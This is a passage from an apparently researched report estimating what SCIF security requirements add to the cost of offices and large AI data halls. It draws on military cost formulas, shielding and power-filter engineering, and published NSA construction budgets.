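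The headquarters costs $161 per square foot, less than the office baseline. The two increments total $429, a premium of 170 percent over the office baseline or 267 percent over the headquarters that contains the SCIF. The $161 may already include some SCIF work, because USACE describes its reference headquarters as having a SCIF. If so, the budget includes part of that cost twice.

A second example puts the same SCIF in a friendly foreign country. The construction increment rises to $252.40 and the security increment to $530.04. Security staff account for 86 percent of the added cost of building abroad.

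### Four domestic cases

The table applies the factors to small and large SCIFs in the lowest threat category. A total of 2.00 means the SCIF requirements add twice the baseline cost, so the finished SCIF costs three times as much as the office.

| SCIF | Construction | Security administration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 square feet, unshielded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Under 5,000 square feet, shielded | 1.70 | 1.10 | 2.80 |
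| 50,000 square feet or more, unshielded | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| 50,000 square feet or more, shielded | 1.40 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

Shielding affects the premium more than size does. It adds 0.80 to the total for any SCIF, while moving from the smallest size bracket to the largest lowers the total by only 0.50. A large shielded SCIF therefore has a higher premium ratio than a small unshielded one.

This makes an early budget risky, because planners often don't know yet whether the SCIF will need shielding. Both TEMPEST answers on the form are for projects with a completed assessment. If the planner in the Corps's example had wrongly assumed no shielding, the budget would have been about $1.5 million short.

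The formula also provides a rare public price for shielding. In the Corps's example, a factor of 0.70 comes to $177 per square foot of floor. But the Corps uses the same factor for every kind of shielding, from foil in the walls to a full metal room, so the $177 is probably too high for foil and may be too low for a metal room.

### Whether security labor costs that much

In the unshielded cases, security administration costs as much as construction or slightly more, which is hard to believe for an ordinary domestic project. At $62 an hour, a rough 2026 billing rate for a CST, the $1,702,500 in the Corps's example would buy about 27,000 hours of work. That is enough to staff a guard post around the clock for two years and employ two more people full time. Such a team might make sense at a site abroad, but according to Cofer and Rau, domestic projects normally need neither cleared guards nor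 CSTs.

More than half of the security cost in that example comes from the threat factor of 0.50, which the Corps links to an observation level of 9 percent. Without that factor, the totals for the four cases would fall to 1.50, 2.30, 1.00 and 1.80. Those totals may be too low, since the factor could also cover a site security manager, whom every project needs. For a domestic SCIF without CSTs, the total is probably between the two sets of figures.

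The construction factors are easier to accept. For unshielded SCIFs they total 0.70 to 1.00, close to the premium of about 100 percent that trade prices suggest for a moderate-sized office SCIF. The comparison is fair because builders' quotes may also exclude security staff. Still, the agreement is only modest evidence, since both figures are rough and neither comes with project data.

### Problems with the formula

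The bulletin expired on October 1, 2014, and follows an outdated version of the Technical Specifications. The Corps cites no projects to support the factors, all of which are multiples of 0.10, so they may be expert judgments rather than averages of real costs. The Army's office price is better supported, since the Corps based most of its price list on bids for at least three recent projects of each building type.

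A SCIF of exactly 5,000 square feet fits two of the formula's size brackets, and choosing the larger one cuts the budget by about $380,000 at the example's baseline. At 50,000 square feet, the drop is about $2.5 million. Every SCIF above that size has the same factors, although one of 600,000 square feet needs less wall per square foot of floor than one of 60,000.

Size also affects the result twice, through the factors and through the baseline. With the Army's 2012 prices, the increment for an unshielded SCIF falls from $513 per square foot at 4,500 square feet to $289 at 100,000, a drop of 44 percent. The factors alone would reduce it by 25 percent. Counting size twice could be justified if the cost per square foot of security work falls faster with size than that of ordinary construction, but the Corps doesn't say whether it considered this when choosing the factors.

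The baseline adjustment is harder to defend when the SCIF is only part of a building. The Corps prices the example as if the SCIF were a separate 7,500-square-foot office, although it shares a roof, foundations and a construction crew with a much larger headquarters. Adjusting the baseline for the size of the whole headquarters would reduce the two increments from $429 to about $360 per square foot.

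The formula's most important limitation for data centers is that it calculates the SCIF increment from the price of an office. USACE also lists an information processing center, a computer building with raised floors and special cooling, at $328 per square foot for 21,000 square feet. An office of that size would have cost about $230 per square foot, but the formula would give both buildings the same SCIF increment.

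The office baseline is a sensible choice for walls and doors, so anyone applying the formula to a GPU hall should keep it. But the resulting increment doesn't reflect the hall's electrical load, which affects the cost of filters and surveillance. The formula could overestimate the added cost of the hall's walls and underestimate that of its power supply.

### The current military office price

The Corps does not appear to have published a successor to the bulletin. The Department of Defense (DoD) issued a new SCIF design manual in 2023, with chapters on planning, design and construction but none on cost. The manual requires every SCIF project that the Corps carries out to include someone from the Corps's Protective Design Center, the office that answered questions about the formula. Planners can presumably still get advice there.

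DoD's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) gives the general method for military construction budgets. Planners start with a standard price per square foot and multiply it by factors for size, location, inflation, new technology, design uncertainty, historic buildings and unusual sites. There is no factor for SCIFs, but planners may list additional costs separately if they document them, and these could include an estimate of the added cost of a SCIF.

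The manual's example starts with a unit price of $503 per square foot for a 45,000-square-foot multipurpose administrative building. Adjustments raise it to $593 for a building at Naval Station Norfolk in Virginia. DoD warns that the $503 may not be current. The example applies inflation from October 2021, so either the price is about five years old or someone updated it without changing the inflation step.

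DoD (2026) publishes the current prices in a spreadsheet that accompanies its *Facilities Pricing Guide*, which it reissued in June as nonmandatory guidance. The prices reflect October 2025 levels, so the current office price may be higher than $503.

Even $503 is about 2.4 times the 2012 list price for an office of the same size. The formula ties the SCIF increment to the office price, so the increment rises by the same proportion. Some of that rise may be unrelated to security. For example, if new energy rules make offices more expensive, the formula also raises the budget for steel mesh and guards.

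The next table applies the old factors to the $503 price, using DoD's size adjustments, which match those in the 2012 list. All amounts are per square foot, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| SCIF | Baseline | Construction increment | Security increment | Total increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 square feet, unshielded | $638 | $638 | $638 | $1,277 |
| 4,500 square feet, shielded | $638 | $1,085 | $702 | $1,787 |
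| 100,000 square feet, unshielded | $471 | $330 | $377 | $706 |
| 100,000 square feet, shielded | $471 | $659 | $424 | $1,083 |

These amounts are high compared with trade prices. The small unshielded SCIF would have a gross price of $1,277 per square foot without security staff, or about $1,915 with them, while Adamo Security's average for work in existing buildings is $600 to $750. Much of the gap comes from the baseline. The military price covers a whole new building, including foundations and roof, whereas JLL's average of $295 covers only fitting out an office. Applying the same construction factor of 1.00 to JLL's price gives a gross price of $590, close to Adamo's range. The formula's ratios are therefore more believable than its dollar amounts, at least for a suite in an existing building.

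The baseline office price also no longer covers installing an intrusion detection system. The Army's 2012 price included installation, but the current guide includes only the conduits, racks and trays, and DoD tells planners to treat installation as a separate cost. A planner who applies the old factors to the new price might therefore leave out the labor to install the alarms.

Shielding is required more often now than in 2012. The Corps assumed no shielding in either example, but the Navy has required it in all new SCIFs since January 2023. NAVFAC (2024), the Navy's construction command, also lists an April 2024 letter on the requirement. For a Navy SCIF the size of the Corps's domestic example, the total factor would be 2.50 instead of 1.70.

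Completed budget forms would be a good test of the formula, but they can be hard to find. The Corps told planners to list the increment as "Enhanced SCIF Construction Cost", but the Air National Guard's *SCIF, SAPF, & AT Guidance* (2025) prohibits the word "SCIF" on DD Form 1391 and requires "Secure Area" instead. A search of the Guard's forms for "SCIF" would therefore find nothing, and a search for "Secure Area" could also find rooms built to other standards.

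## How each cost grows with floor area and power

The Army formula prices a SCIF by the square foot, but a builder buys few of its parts that way. A larger room needs more wall, though not in proportion to its floor, and usually still needs only one combination lock. The cost of power filters depends on the electrical load, not the room's size. The table groups costs by what they grow with and compares a 2,000-square-foot room 10 feet high with a 200,000-square-foot hall 20 feet high.

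| Cost | Grows with | Change from the room to the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Design, security plan, primary lock, alarm control unit | The project | Small, apart from design |
| Secondary doors, alarm switches, card readers | Number of doors | Depends on exits and loading doors |
| Hardened and acoustic walls, foil on walls only | Perimeter and height | 20 times as much |
| Extra roof layers | Floor area | 100 times as much |
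| Foil or steel on all six sides | Enclosed surface | 75 times as much |
| Power filters, coolant pipes and air vents through the shield | Megawatts | None if the load is the same |
| Surveillance, escorts and searches | Hours of labor | Depends on the whole job, including power and cooling work |

Project costs per square foot become very small as floor area grows. The fixed cost of $123,000 implied by Adamo Security's prices comes to about $62 per square foot in the small room and 62 cents in the hall. The hall would cost more to design, but even ten times the fixed cost would be only about $6 per square foot. Doors also become a minor expense. The hall needs more of them because fire codes limit how far people may walk to an exit, but it might have only 12 doors to the small room's two, with 100 times the floor area.

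### Wall and shield area in a square room

Take a square room with sides *L* feet long and walls *h* feet high. Its floor area is *L*², and its four walls have a total area of 4*Lh*. Dividing the second by the first gives:

wall area per square foot of floor = 4*h* ÷ *L*

A complete shield also covers the floor and ceiling, each with an area of *L*², so:

shield area per square foot of floor = 2 + 4*h* ÷ *L*

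| | Small room | Large hall |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 2,000 square feet | 200,000 square feet |
| Length of each side | 44.7 feet | 447 feet |
| Height | 10 feet | 20 feet |
| Wall per square foot of floor | 0.89 square feet | 0.18 square feet |
| Six-sided shield per square foot of floor | 2.89 square feet | 2.18 square feet |

Wall area per square foot of floor falls fivefold, but shield area per square foot of floor falls by only a quarter. A one-story shield covers the floor and ceiling as well as the walls, so it needs at least two square feet of material per square foot of floor in a hall of any size. The Army's shielding factor is the same for every size of SCIF, which is roughly consistent with this geometry.

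The choice of shielding standard affects cost much more in a large hall than in a small room. As a room gets larger, the cost of wall-only foil per square foot of floor falls as quickly as the cost of the walls. A six-sided enclosure has 3 times the shielded area of wall-only foil in the small room and 12 times in the hall, and its materials are also more expensive.

The building's shape matters less. A hall four times as long as it is wide has 25 percent more wall than a square one of the same area, but only 2 percent more shielding.

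These ratios assume that a square foot of shield costs the same at both sizes, which may not be true. Small rooms usually have bolted panels, but the Naval Facilities Engineering Command handbook *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988) suggests that welded steel becomes more economical above about 1,000 square feet. Welded shields also last better, because the contacts between bolted panels can oxidize and start to leak.

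Welding offers few obvious economies of scale. The handbook describes 4-by-8-foot sheets, with a continuous weld along every seam and an electronic leak test. At that sheet size, the small room would have about 0.4 miles of seams and the hall about 31 miles. The handbook also recommends that builders of large, complex shields first make and test an eight-foot cube with samples of every joint. The cube is made once per project, and its cost is trivial for a hall of this size.

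### Floors, roofs and joints in a large shield

If the TEMPEST authority agrees, leaving the floor slab unshielded would cut the hall's shield area by 46 percent, from 2.18 to 1.18 square feet per square foot of floor. That could save more than any change to the walls.

Military specifications for stronger shields are stricter. USACE's *RFI/EMI Shielding* (2007), a template for construction contracts, calls for a steel floor joined to the walls. The builder pours another concrete slab, normally four inches thick, on top of the steel. For the large hall, this slab would take about 2,500 cubic yards. The Air Force opposes the slab because it makes the steel hard to test and repair.

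ETS-Lindgren's *EMP Solutions* describes an 84,000-square-foot public utility building with a floor of welded steel plates. That shield protects against electromagnetic pulses, such as those from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere, so it doesn't show that a SCIF needs a steel floor. An eavesdropper would have trouble getting under a data hall, and damp soil absorbs radio waves. But if the wall shield stops at the slab, signals may leak through the joint around the edge, so the TEMPEST authority could still ask for some treatment of that joint.

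The columns that support the roof add joints to the shield but little area. With columns every 50 feet, the hall would have 64 of them inside, and the builder would have to weld each one to the shield or box it in. Boxes two feet square would increase the shield area by about 2 percent, but each would have to connect to the floor and ceiling shields without gaps. Wider roof spans need fewer columns but heavier steel, and the ceiling shield has to tolerate more movement.

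Steel also expands when heated, by about 6.5 millionths of its length for each degree Fahrenheit. A 447-foot wall that warms by 50 degrees grows by 1.7 inches, while a 45-foot wall grows by less than a fifth of an inch. Naval Facilities Engineering Command warns that very large welded shields may need expansion joints, and that sun exposure during construction can split the seams. An expansion joint has to move while keeping electrical contact along its whole length, so it should cost more than an ordinary weld.

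The standard specifications offer little guidance on large shielded enclosures. NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026) replaced the USACE template in May, but neither document covers expansion joints. NAVFAC's separate specification for demountable shielded rooms stops at 500 square feet, and designers of larger enclosures must consult NAVFAC before they begin. The price of an ordinary shielded room is therefore a weak basis for budgeting a hall hundreds of times larger.

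### Several halls, two stories or shielded racks

Dividing a large hall into compartments adds back some of the wall cost that its size avoids. Four square SCIFs, each with its own walls, double the wall area to 0.36 square feet per square foot of floor. Sharing walls between neighbors reduces that to 0.27. Giving each SCIF a complete shield takes only 8 percent more material than shielding the hall as a whole, but it requires more doors and more entry points for power and coolant.

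A second story reduces the shield area per square foot of floor, because one roof and one bottom shield serve two floors. If the two stories of the utility's 84,000-square-foot building are equal in area and each 20 feet high, its shield covers about 1.39 square feet per square foot of floor, compared with 2.28 for a single-story building with the same floor area. The savings may be hard to get in a GPU hall. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from a society of heating and cooling engineers, says that the weight of AI racks favors reinforced slabs on the ground.

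An owner could also shield each rack instead of the room. A cabinet 2 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 7.5 feet high has 106 square feet of surface, so 5,000 cabinets have about 530,000 square feet, more than the large hall has. Racks are already mostly metal, which could make them cheaper to convert, but each would need its own shielded door, filters and cooling connections. Shielding individual racks makes more sense if only a few of them handle sensitive data.

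### Fitting the same power into less floor

Ordinary data centers still use little power per rack. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed operators for the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* and found that the typical rack averages just over 11 kilowatts. Excluding a small number of high-density sites, the average is 7.8 kilowatts, and racks of 4 to 5 kilowatts remain the most common.

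GPU racks use far more than 10 kilowatts each. *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026) gives a maximum of 142 kilowatts for a rack of Nvidia's GB300 system and an expected 220 kilowatts for the next generation, VR200. Computing that draws 50 megawatts needs 5,000 racks at 10 kilowatts each, but only 353 at 142 kilowatts.

The table assumes a square hall 20 feet high, with 40 square feet of floor per rack to allow for aisles and nearby equipment. The areas are per megawatt of computing.

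| | 10 kW racks | 142 kW racks | 220 kW racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks for 50 megawatts | 5,000 | 353 | 228 |
| Floor (square feet) | 4,000 | 282 | 182 |
| Wall (square feet) | 716 | 190 | 153 |
| Six-sided shield (square feet) | 8,716 | 755 | 518 |
| Current at 480 volts (amperes per phase) | 1,203 | 1,203 | 1,203 |

Raising rack power from 10 to 142 kilowatts cuts the shield per megawatt by a factor of 11.5 and the wall by a factor of 3.8. The wall shrinks less because its length grows with the square root of the floor area. The electric current doesn't change, so the hall needs the same filter capacity.

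The real reduction in floor area may be smaller, because dense racks need pumps and power equipment beside them and 40 square feet per rack may not be enough. Even at 80 square feet per rack, the GB300 hall would need only about 28,000 square feet, a seventh of the area that 10-kilowatt racks need.

Higher power density raises the premium per square foot but lowers the premium per megawatt. The GB300 hall has 0.67 square feet of wall per square foot of floor, almost as much as the small SCIF, and its filters serve 14 times as many megawatts per square foot of floor as those in the 10-kilowatt hall. A budget officer who compares the two halls by the square foot could wrongly conclude that the GB300 hall is more expensive.

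A smaller hall probably reduces surveillance costs less than shielding costs. It takes fewer hours to frame and finish, but electricians and pipefitters still have to install power and cooling for the same 50 megawatts.

### Power filters at tens of megawatts

Large data halls commonly receive three-phase power at 480 volts. The current in each phase conductor is:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

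A 50-megawatt load draws about 60,000 amperes if the equipment uses the supply efficiently. No catalog filter can carry nearly that much current, so the designer has to divide the supply among many circuits.

TDK Electronics' *EMC Filters for Shielded Rooms* lists power-line filters of up to 250 amperes, or up to 500 amperes for models with pulse protection. ETS-Lindgren's *N258X Series High Current RFI/EMP Power Filters* describes filters that carry up to 800 amperes per phase and 400 on the neutral wire. Mouser's *TDK Filters for Shielded Rooms* mentions custom cabinets of up to 4,000 amperes. USACE considers filters above 1,000 amperes nonstandard and says they may need testing by an independent organization.

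Each conductor, including the neutral, needs its own filter. With 800-ampere filters, the 50-megawatt hall would need 76 sets of four, or 304 filters. Computer power supplies can distort the current, adding components at multiples of 60 hertz that may damage the filters. USACE recommends using filters at half their rating for such loads, which would raise the total to 151 sets. Alternatively, the owner could install special transformers between the filters and the computers. If the servers draw a smooth enough current, the owner may need neither measure.

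Backup power increases the number of filter sets again if the duplicate supplies cross the shield separately. Two complete supplies would need 302 sets at half rating. Loizeau describes AI data centers that instead share reserve equipment, with four units for every three the load requires, which would reduce the number to 201. Joining the supplies outside the shield would avoid the extra filters, but a failure at that point could shut down the computers.

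Almost no filter prices are public. Maden's *High Performance Shielded Facility Room Power Line Filter* lists a four-line, 800-ampere unit for $5,999.99. The listing is poor evidence because it also gives a price of $310 and states the filter's volume in bushels. At $6,000 per unit, filters would cost about $9,000 per megawatt if run at their full rating, or $18,000 at half. Even at ten times that price, filters run at half their rating would add less than 2 percent to the cost of a data center built for $10 million per megawatt.

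Installation could cost more than the filters. Naval Facilities Engineering Command notes that filters above 100 amperes can be large, heavy and hot, so they need structural support, ventilation and room for maintenance. USACE allows filters to reduce the voltage by up to 2 percent, so at 50 megawatts the load current could produce up to about one megawatt of heat in them. The utility's shielded building already has filters for a 6.5-megawatt supply, but a 50-megawatt hall would need nearly eight times that capacity.

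A higher voltage could reduce the number of filters. ASHRAE expects AI data centers to adopt 800-volt direct current, which needs two main conductors instead of four. If the power is converted to direct current outside the shield, the hall would need about 158 filters of 800 amperes at full rating, compared with 304. These filters would have to be suitable for direct current, and the ETS-Lindgren filters for three-phase supplies may not be.

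Bringing in power at 13,800 volts would cut the current to about 2,100 amperes per phase. But the transformers would then have to be inside the shield, and the filters would have to be rated for far more than the 690 volts of TDK's higher-voltage catalog models.

### Openings for air and water

If air carries the heat out through the shield, the openings must be very large. Removing 50 megawatts of heat with a temperature rise of 25 degrees Fahrenheit takes about 6.3 million cubic feet of air per minute. Naval Facilities Engineering Command recommends keeping the air below 1,000 feet per minute at the honeycomb vents. The hall would therefore need at least 6,300 square feet of vents for incoming air and the same for outgoing air, or about 2,100 two-by-three-foot panels in total.

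These vents would take up 35 percent of the wall area in the hall of 10-kilowatt racks. In the smaller GB300 hall, they would be larger than all four walls combined.

For air-cooled racks, the owner can put cooling units inside the hall to transfer heat from the air to chilled water, so that only the water crosses the shield. The openings for cooling then need to fit only water pipes, even though air cools the racks.

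Water carries much more heat than the same volume of air. If the water warms by 18 degrees Fahrenheit, the hall needs about 19,000 gallons per minute. At eight feet per second, that flow needs supply and return pipes with a combined cross-section of about 11 square feet, compared with 12,600 square feet of air vents. Doubling the temperature rise would halve both the flow and the pipe area.

The number of pipes depends on the highest frequency the shield must block, because it limits their diameter. USACE limits pipes to four inches in diameter for blocking signals up to 1 gigahertz. At that size, the hall would need 122 pipes, half for supply and half for return. But the limit appears to assume that the pipes are full of air. Half-inch tubes would be safer for water, but the hall would need about 7,700 of them, probably in bundles welded into steel plates.

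Direct liquid cooling, which pumps coolant through metal plates on the chips, still leaves some heat in the air. If 10 percent of the heat stayed in the air, removing it would take more than 1,200 square feet of honeycomb vents, or 13 percent of the GB300 hall's wall area. A few cooling units inside the hall could transfer this heat to the water too, and the hall would then need vents mainly to supply fresh air for people.

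An unshielded hall avoids most of these costs. Large air ducts would still need bars, and the total would grow with the airflow, but seven 12-inch coolant pipes in each direction would be enough for 50 megawatts.

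## What large classified buildings and data centers have cost

The government has published budgets for several very large SCIFs, whereas trade prices mostly describe office suites and the Army formula cites no projects. Most of these SCIFs belong to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, which is gradually replacing its old buildings at Fort Meade, Maryland. NSA itemizes each project on DD Form 1391 and, unlike the Air National Guard, uses the term "SCIF" on its forms.

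### An office building that is all SCIF

East Campus Building 5 will be a multistory operations building of 760,000 square feet with a full basement. According to the National Security Agency's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025), the whole structure has to meet SCIF standards. The operations building costs $570.8 million, or $751.11 per square foot. A parking garage and some smaller items raise the cost of the primary facilities to $726.1 million. Site work, contingency, supervision and other costs bring the project total to $885 million.

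The form does not list the cost of the SCIF requirements separately. The $751.11 covers the perimeter walls and acoustic partitions, but also the elevators and the dining area.

Two smaller budget lines do concern security. NSA budgets $10 million in "special costs" for workers' clearances and for the time that crews lose to escorts. That is 1.4 percent of the cost of the primary facilities, or $13 per square foot of the operations building. It budgets another $27.9 million, or $37 per square foot, for antiterrorism measures. These include fences, bollards and a structure that won't collapse if one part fails, all of which a large military office might need anyway. They also include intrusion detection and "architectural shielding," a term NSA doesn't explain, so this line may include some of the SCIF work.

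The special costs are far lower than the Army formula would predict. The formula's security factor for an unshielded SCIF of this size is 0.80. Applied to $471 per square foot, the military office price for a 100,000-square-foot building, it gives about $286 million, nearly 29 times NSA's figure. NSA may pay for guards and construction surveillance technicians (CSTs) from another budget, because the builder is not allowed to employ them. An Army solicitation for another building at Fort Meade, reposted by the federal contract notice site SamSearch (2026), includes moving the CSTs' trailers, so CSTs do work there. Still, a few teams of technicians would not account for the $276 million difference. The Corps's security factors are probably far too high for a large building on a guarded domestic base.

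The same $471 per square foot can serve as a rough baseline for the construction cost. Adjusted for local prices at Fort Meade, it becomes $462, which gives Building 5 an increment of about $290 per square foot and a premium ratio of 0.63. This adjustment uses NSA's June 2025 local cost index for Fort Meade, 0.98. NSA's March 2023 index was 1.06, which would lower the ratio to 0.50.

Both ratios reflect more than the cost of meeting the SCIF rules. Building 5 also has raised floors, redundant power supplies, battery backup and an indoor garage for government vehicles, none of which a standard office needs. The SCIF work therefore probably adds less than $290 per square foot, unless NSA pays for a lot of it from other budgets.

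### Equipment and late increases

NSA plans to spend $193.5 million from its operating budget on furniture, security equipment, computers and similar items for Building 5. Including this spending would add $255 per square foot, raising the building's price from $751 to about $1,006 per square foot. The form doesn't list the cost of the security equipment separately.

The unit price also leaves out an $80 million cost increase in October 2024, four months after the planned contract award. NSA raised the authorized total to $965 million without giving a reason and did not revise the line items, which still add up to $885 million. If the increase were spread evenly over the project, the operations building would cost about $819 per square foot.

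The project's cost had already risen before then. In March 2022, the National Security Agency's *FY 2023 Military Construction Project Data* (2022) listed $756 million for a future project that appears to be Building 5. The total has since risen 28 percent, although the planned parking area grew only 6 percent. The *FYDP*, the multiyear spending plan of the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), includes another $180 million for the building in 2027. This matches the amount NSA still expected to need, so the total appears to have held at $965 million.

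Separately funded equipment can cost more than the building. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2012 Budget Estimates* (2011) include a 28,000-square-foot SCIF addition at Fort Gordon, Georgia. Construction was budgeted at $7.6 million, or $271 per square foot. Equipment, furniture, computers and security fit-up from other budgets came to $12.95 million, or $463 per square foot. The budgeted price was therefore $271 per square foot without these items and $734 with them.

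The Fort Gordon addition is one of the few projects in these budgets with a construction line only for SCIF space. The Army's 2012 price for an office of similar size was about $230 per square foot, or $193 after adjusting for Georgia's lower construction costs. By that comparison, the SCIF's premium was about 40 percent, less than half of what trade prices suggest. But the addition could use the existing building's backup power and cooling, and the alarms may have been in the other budget. The true premium may be 40 percent, but the form isn't enough to establish it.

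### Buildings with the same rules and different prices

SCIFs on the same campus differ noticeably in cost, which suggests that the SCIF requirements do not determine most of a building's price. The National Security Agency's *FY 2024 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2023) covers two more Fort Meade projects that must meet SCIF standards throughout: East Campus Building 4 and a combined operations building and records center.

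| | Building 5 | Building 4 | Operations and records center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (square feet) | 760,000 | 857,335 | 339,043 |
| Construction price per square foot | $751 | $573 | $669 to $1,460 |
| Special costs per square foot | $13 | $18 | $26 |
| Antiterrorism measures per square foot | $37 | $19 | $70 |
| Separately funded equipment per square foot | $255 | $160 | $107 |

Building 5 costs 31 percent more per square foot than Building 4, although their descriptions are nearly identical. NSA scheduled Building 4's contract for April 2022 and Building 5's for June 2024, so much of the difference is probably due to rising construction prices. Stricter shielding could also have contributed, but neither form mentions a change in the requirements, and the special costs fell from $15.4 million to $10 million.

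The records center has the widest range of prices. Its operations space costs $669 per square foot and its storage area costs $1,460, though both are SCIFs. Most of the gap comes from ordinary building features in the storage area, which has a 30-foot ceiling, controlled humidity, a cold room and very flat concrete floors.

The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Budget Estimates* (2012) lists an older NSA project, Recapitalization Building 1 at Fort Meade, at $541.50 per square foot and an ordinary finance office in Texas at $203.22. The 166 percent difference shouldn't be read as a classified-building premium, because NSA wanted Building 1 for equipment with high power and cooling demands, and SCIF standards don't appear on its project form. Building 4, which has SCIF standards throughout, cost only 6 percent more per square foot than Building 1 about a decade later.

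The newest project, described in the solicitation on SamSearch, is a building of about 750,000 square feet for the Cyber National Mission Force, part of US Cyber Command. The Department of War's *FY 2027 Budget Estimates* request authority to spend $1.34 billion for the command, which equals the total planned for that building over several years. Including parking and site work, the project would cost about $1,790 per square foot, compared with $1,270 for Building 5 and $935 for Building 4. The total comes without an itemized form, so the reason for the increase is unknown.

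### Two data centers measured by the megawatt

NSA has also built two of the largest classified data centers on public record. The High Performance Computing Center at Fort Meade has 60 megawatts of computing power and about 70,000 square feet of computer space in a complex of about 570,000 square feet. It has TEMPEST protection and shielding against electromagnetic pulses. The main construction contract was $564.7 million, or $9.4 million per megawatt. The Utah Data Center at Camp Williams has 65 megawatts and 100,000 square feet of computer floor. Its contract was $1.2 billion, or about $18 million per megawatt.

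In a third project, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images and maps, asked for money in 2011 to equip an unfinished data room at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. The Department of Defense budgeted $1,400 per square foot for 29,500 square feet, with 150 watts of electrical capacity per square foot, a total of about 4.4 megawatts.

| | NGA data room | Fort Meade | Utah |
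|---|---|---|---|
| Watts per square foot of computer floor | 150 | 857 | 650 |
| Budget for primary facilities | $41.3 million | $567.8 million | $1,139.5 million |
| Cost per square foot of computer floor | $1,400 | $8,112 | $11,395 |
| Cost per megawatt | $9.3 million | $9.5 million | $17.5 million |

Fort Meade's computer floor costs almost six times as much per square foot as NGA's but nearly the same per megawatt, as one would expect if power and cooling equipment accounts for most of the cost. The match is partly coincidence, since NGA already had the building that houses its room and budgeted its new generators separately. Including the generators and other supporting work raises NGA's cost to $11.1 million per megawatt.

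Ordinary government prices of the time are a poor baseline for these buildings. Fort Meade's primary facilities cost about $996 per square foot of the whole complex, three times the Army's 2012 price for an information processing center. But the Army's price was for a much smaller building that surely had far less power.

### Where the SCIF work appears in the data center budgets

The fiscal 2012 and 2013 budget books itemize the costs of both data centers, but neither has a line for SCIF construction, TEMPEST or shielding. The closest line is "Building Enhancements." Elsewhere on the forms, NSA says that enhancements for computing and security include construction as a SCIF and antiterrorism measures. Because antiterrorism measures also have their own line, "Building Enhancements" probably covers SCIF work plus some features for the computers.

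These are the Department of Defense's fiscal 2013 figures, in millions of dollars:

| Budget line | Fort Meade | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 225.0 | 648.8 |
| Mechanical | 118.4 | 215.2 |
| Building enhancements | 65.2 | 111.3 |
| Building shells | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| Building security (antiterrorism) | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| Other primary facilities | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| Site perimeter security | 21.7 | 26.8 |
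| Construction security | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| Other supporting facilities | 149.8 | 153.7 |
| Total construction | 748.4 | 1,330.1 |

Contingency, supervision and design raise the totals to $860.6 million for Fort Meade and $1,529.5 million for Utah.

The enhancements cost $1.09 million per megawatt at Fort Meade and $1.71 million in Utah, or 58 percent more. Per square foot of computer floor, they cost $931 at Fort Meade and $1,113 in Utah, or 20 percent more. SCIF costs therefore seem to follow floor area more closely than power, as one would expect because larger spaces need more wall and shielding, but two projects are too few to be sure.

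We can check the $65.2 million for enhancements at Fort Meade against the Army formula. The formula multiplies construction cost by 1.40 for a large shielded SCIF, which raises the 2012 office price from about $193 to $270 per square foot. At that premium, the added cost would be $19 million if only the computer space were a SCIF and $154 million if the entire complex were. The $65.2 million falls between the two, which is reasonable for a site where some of the plant is outside the secure perimeter.

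"Construction security", which presumably covers controlling the site and watching the builders, costs about $0.15 million per megawatt at both data centers. For the hypothetical 50-megawatt hall discussed earlier, surveillance at the Army's lowest observation level would cost $8.7 million, or $0.17 million per megawatt. The similar figures lend that estimate some support, although its crew size was invented and its wages were from more recent years. Spread over the whole Fort Meade complex, construction security costs $16 per square foot, in the same range as the special costs of the three NSA office projects.

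All these budget lines are planning estimates, not final costs. NSA used parametric estimates, which calculate a project's cost from a few basic quantities, such as its power. It probably reused the figure for site preparation, which is exactly $19.38 million for both the Maryland and Utah data centers. The Utah lines are the same in both budget books, even though construction started in 2009, according to the forms. For Fort Meade, the Department of Defense's fiscal 2013 book shifts $5 million from the visitor center to general construction, compared with the fiscal 2012 book, and leaves the total unchanged. Between the two books, the cost of equipment that NSA expected to buy from other budgets fell from $112 million to $40 million.

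### Why subtracting a commercial price fails

Subtracting the price of a comparable commercial data center from the contract price gives an estimate of the SCIF premium, but the estimate depends heavily on the commercial price assumed. If a comparable commercial project cost $8 million per megawatt at the time, the premium would be 18 percent for Fort Meade and 131 percent for Utah. If it cost $10 million, the premiums would be −6 percent and 85 percent.

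No choice of commercial price can fix this, because the two data centers have almost word-for-word the same SCIF requirements, yet their contracts differ by about $9 million per megawatt. If anything, Fort Meade should have the higher premium, since only it is known to have both TEMPEST and pulse protection.

Utah's primary facilities cost $8.1 million more per megawatt than Fort Meade's, and electrical and mechanical work makes up 94 percent of the gap in the budget lines. Utah's form lists a dedicated substation for every critical battery backup system, generators with pollution controls, and fuel storage as requirements. Fort Meade's form has a shorter list of electrical requirements and includes backup generation "to support critical processes," which may mean that some computers could be left without it. An owner might accept that for a supercomputer, because it can often resume a calculation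 after an outage. Utah's floors also had to carry 1,200 pounds per square foot, twice Fort Meade's requirement.

The budget doesn't show how to divide the cost of shielding between pulse protection and TEMPEST, because a welded steel enclosure built to withstand an electromagnetic pulse also blocks most of the signals that TEMPEST rules cover. If NSA would have bought the enclosure anyway, TEMPEST added little to the cost, but if TEMPEST already required a metal room, pulse protection was cheap to add. A commercial data center would normally have neither pulse protection nor TEMPEST shielding.

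The Fort Meade complex also has about 500,000 square feet of non-computer space, including offices and equipment rooms, which a commercial developer might build more cheaply or arrange differently. Site utilities are another large expense. Of the $180.6 million for supporting facilities, $106.5 million is for "general construction," which the earlier budget book describes as water, sewer and gas. A developer who chose a site with good utilities could avoid much of this expense, whether or not the building was a SCIF.

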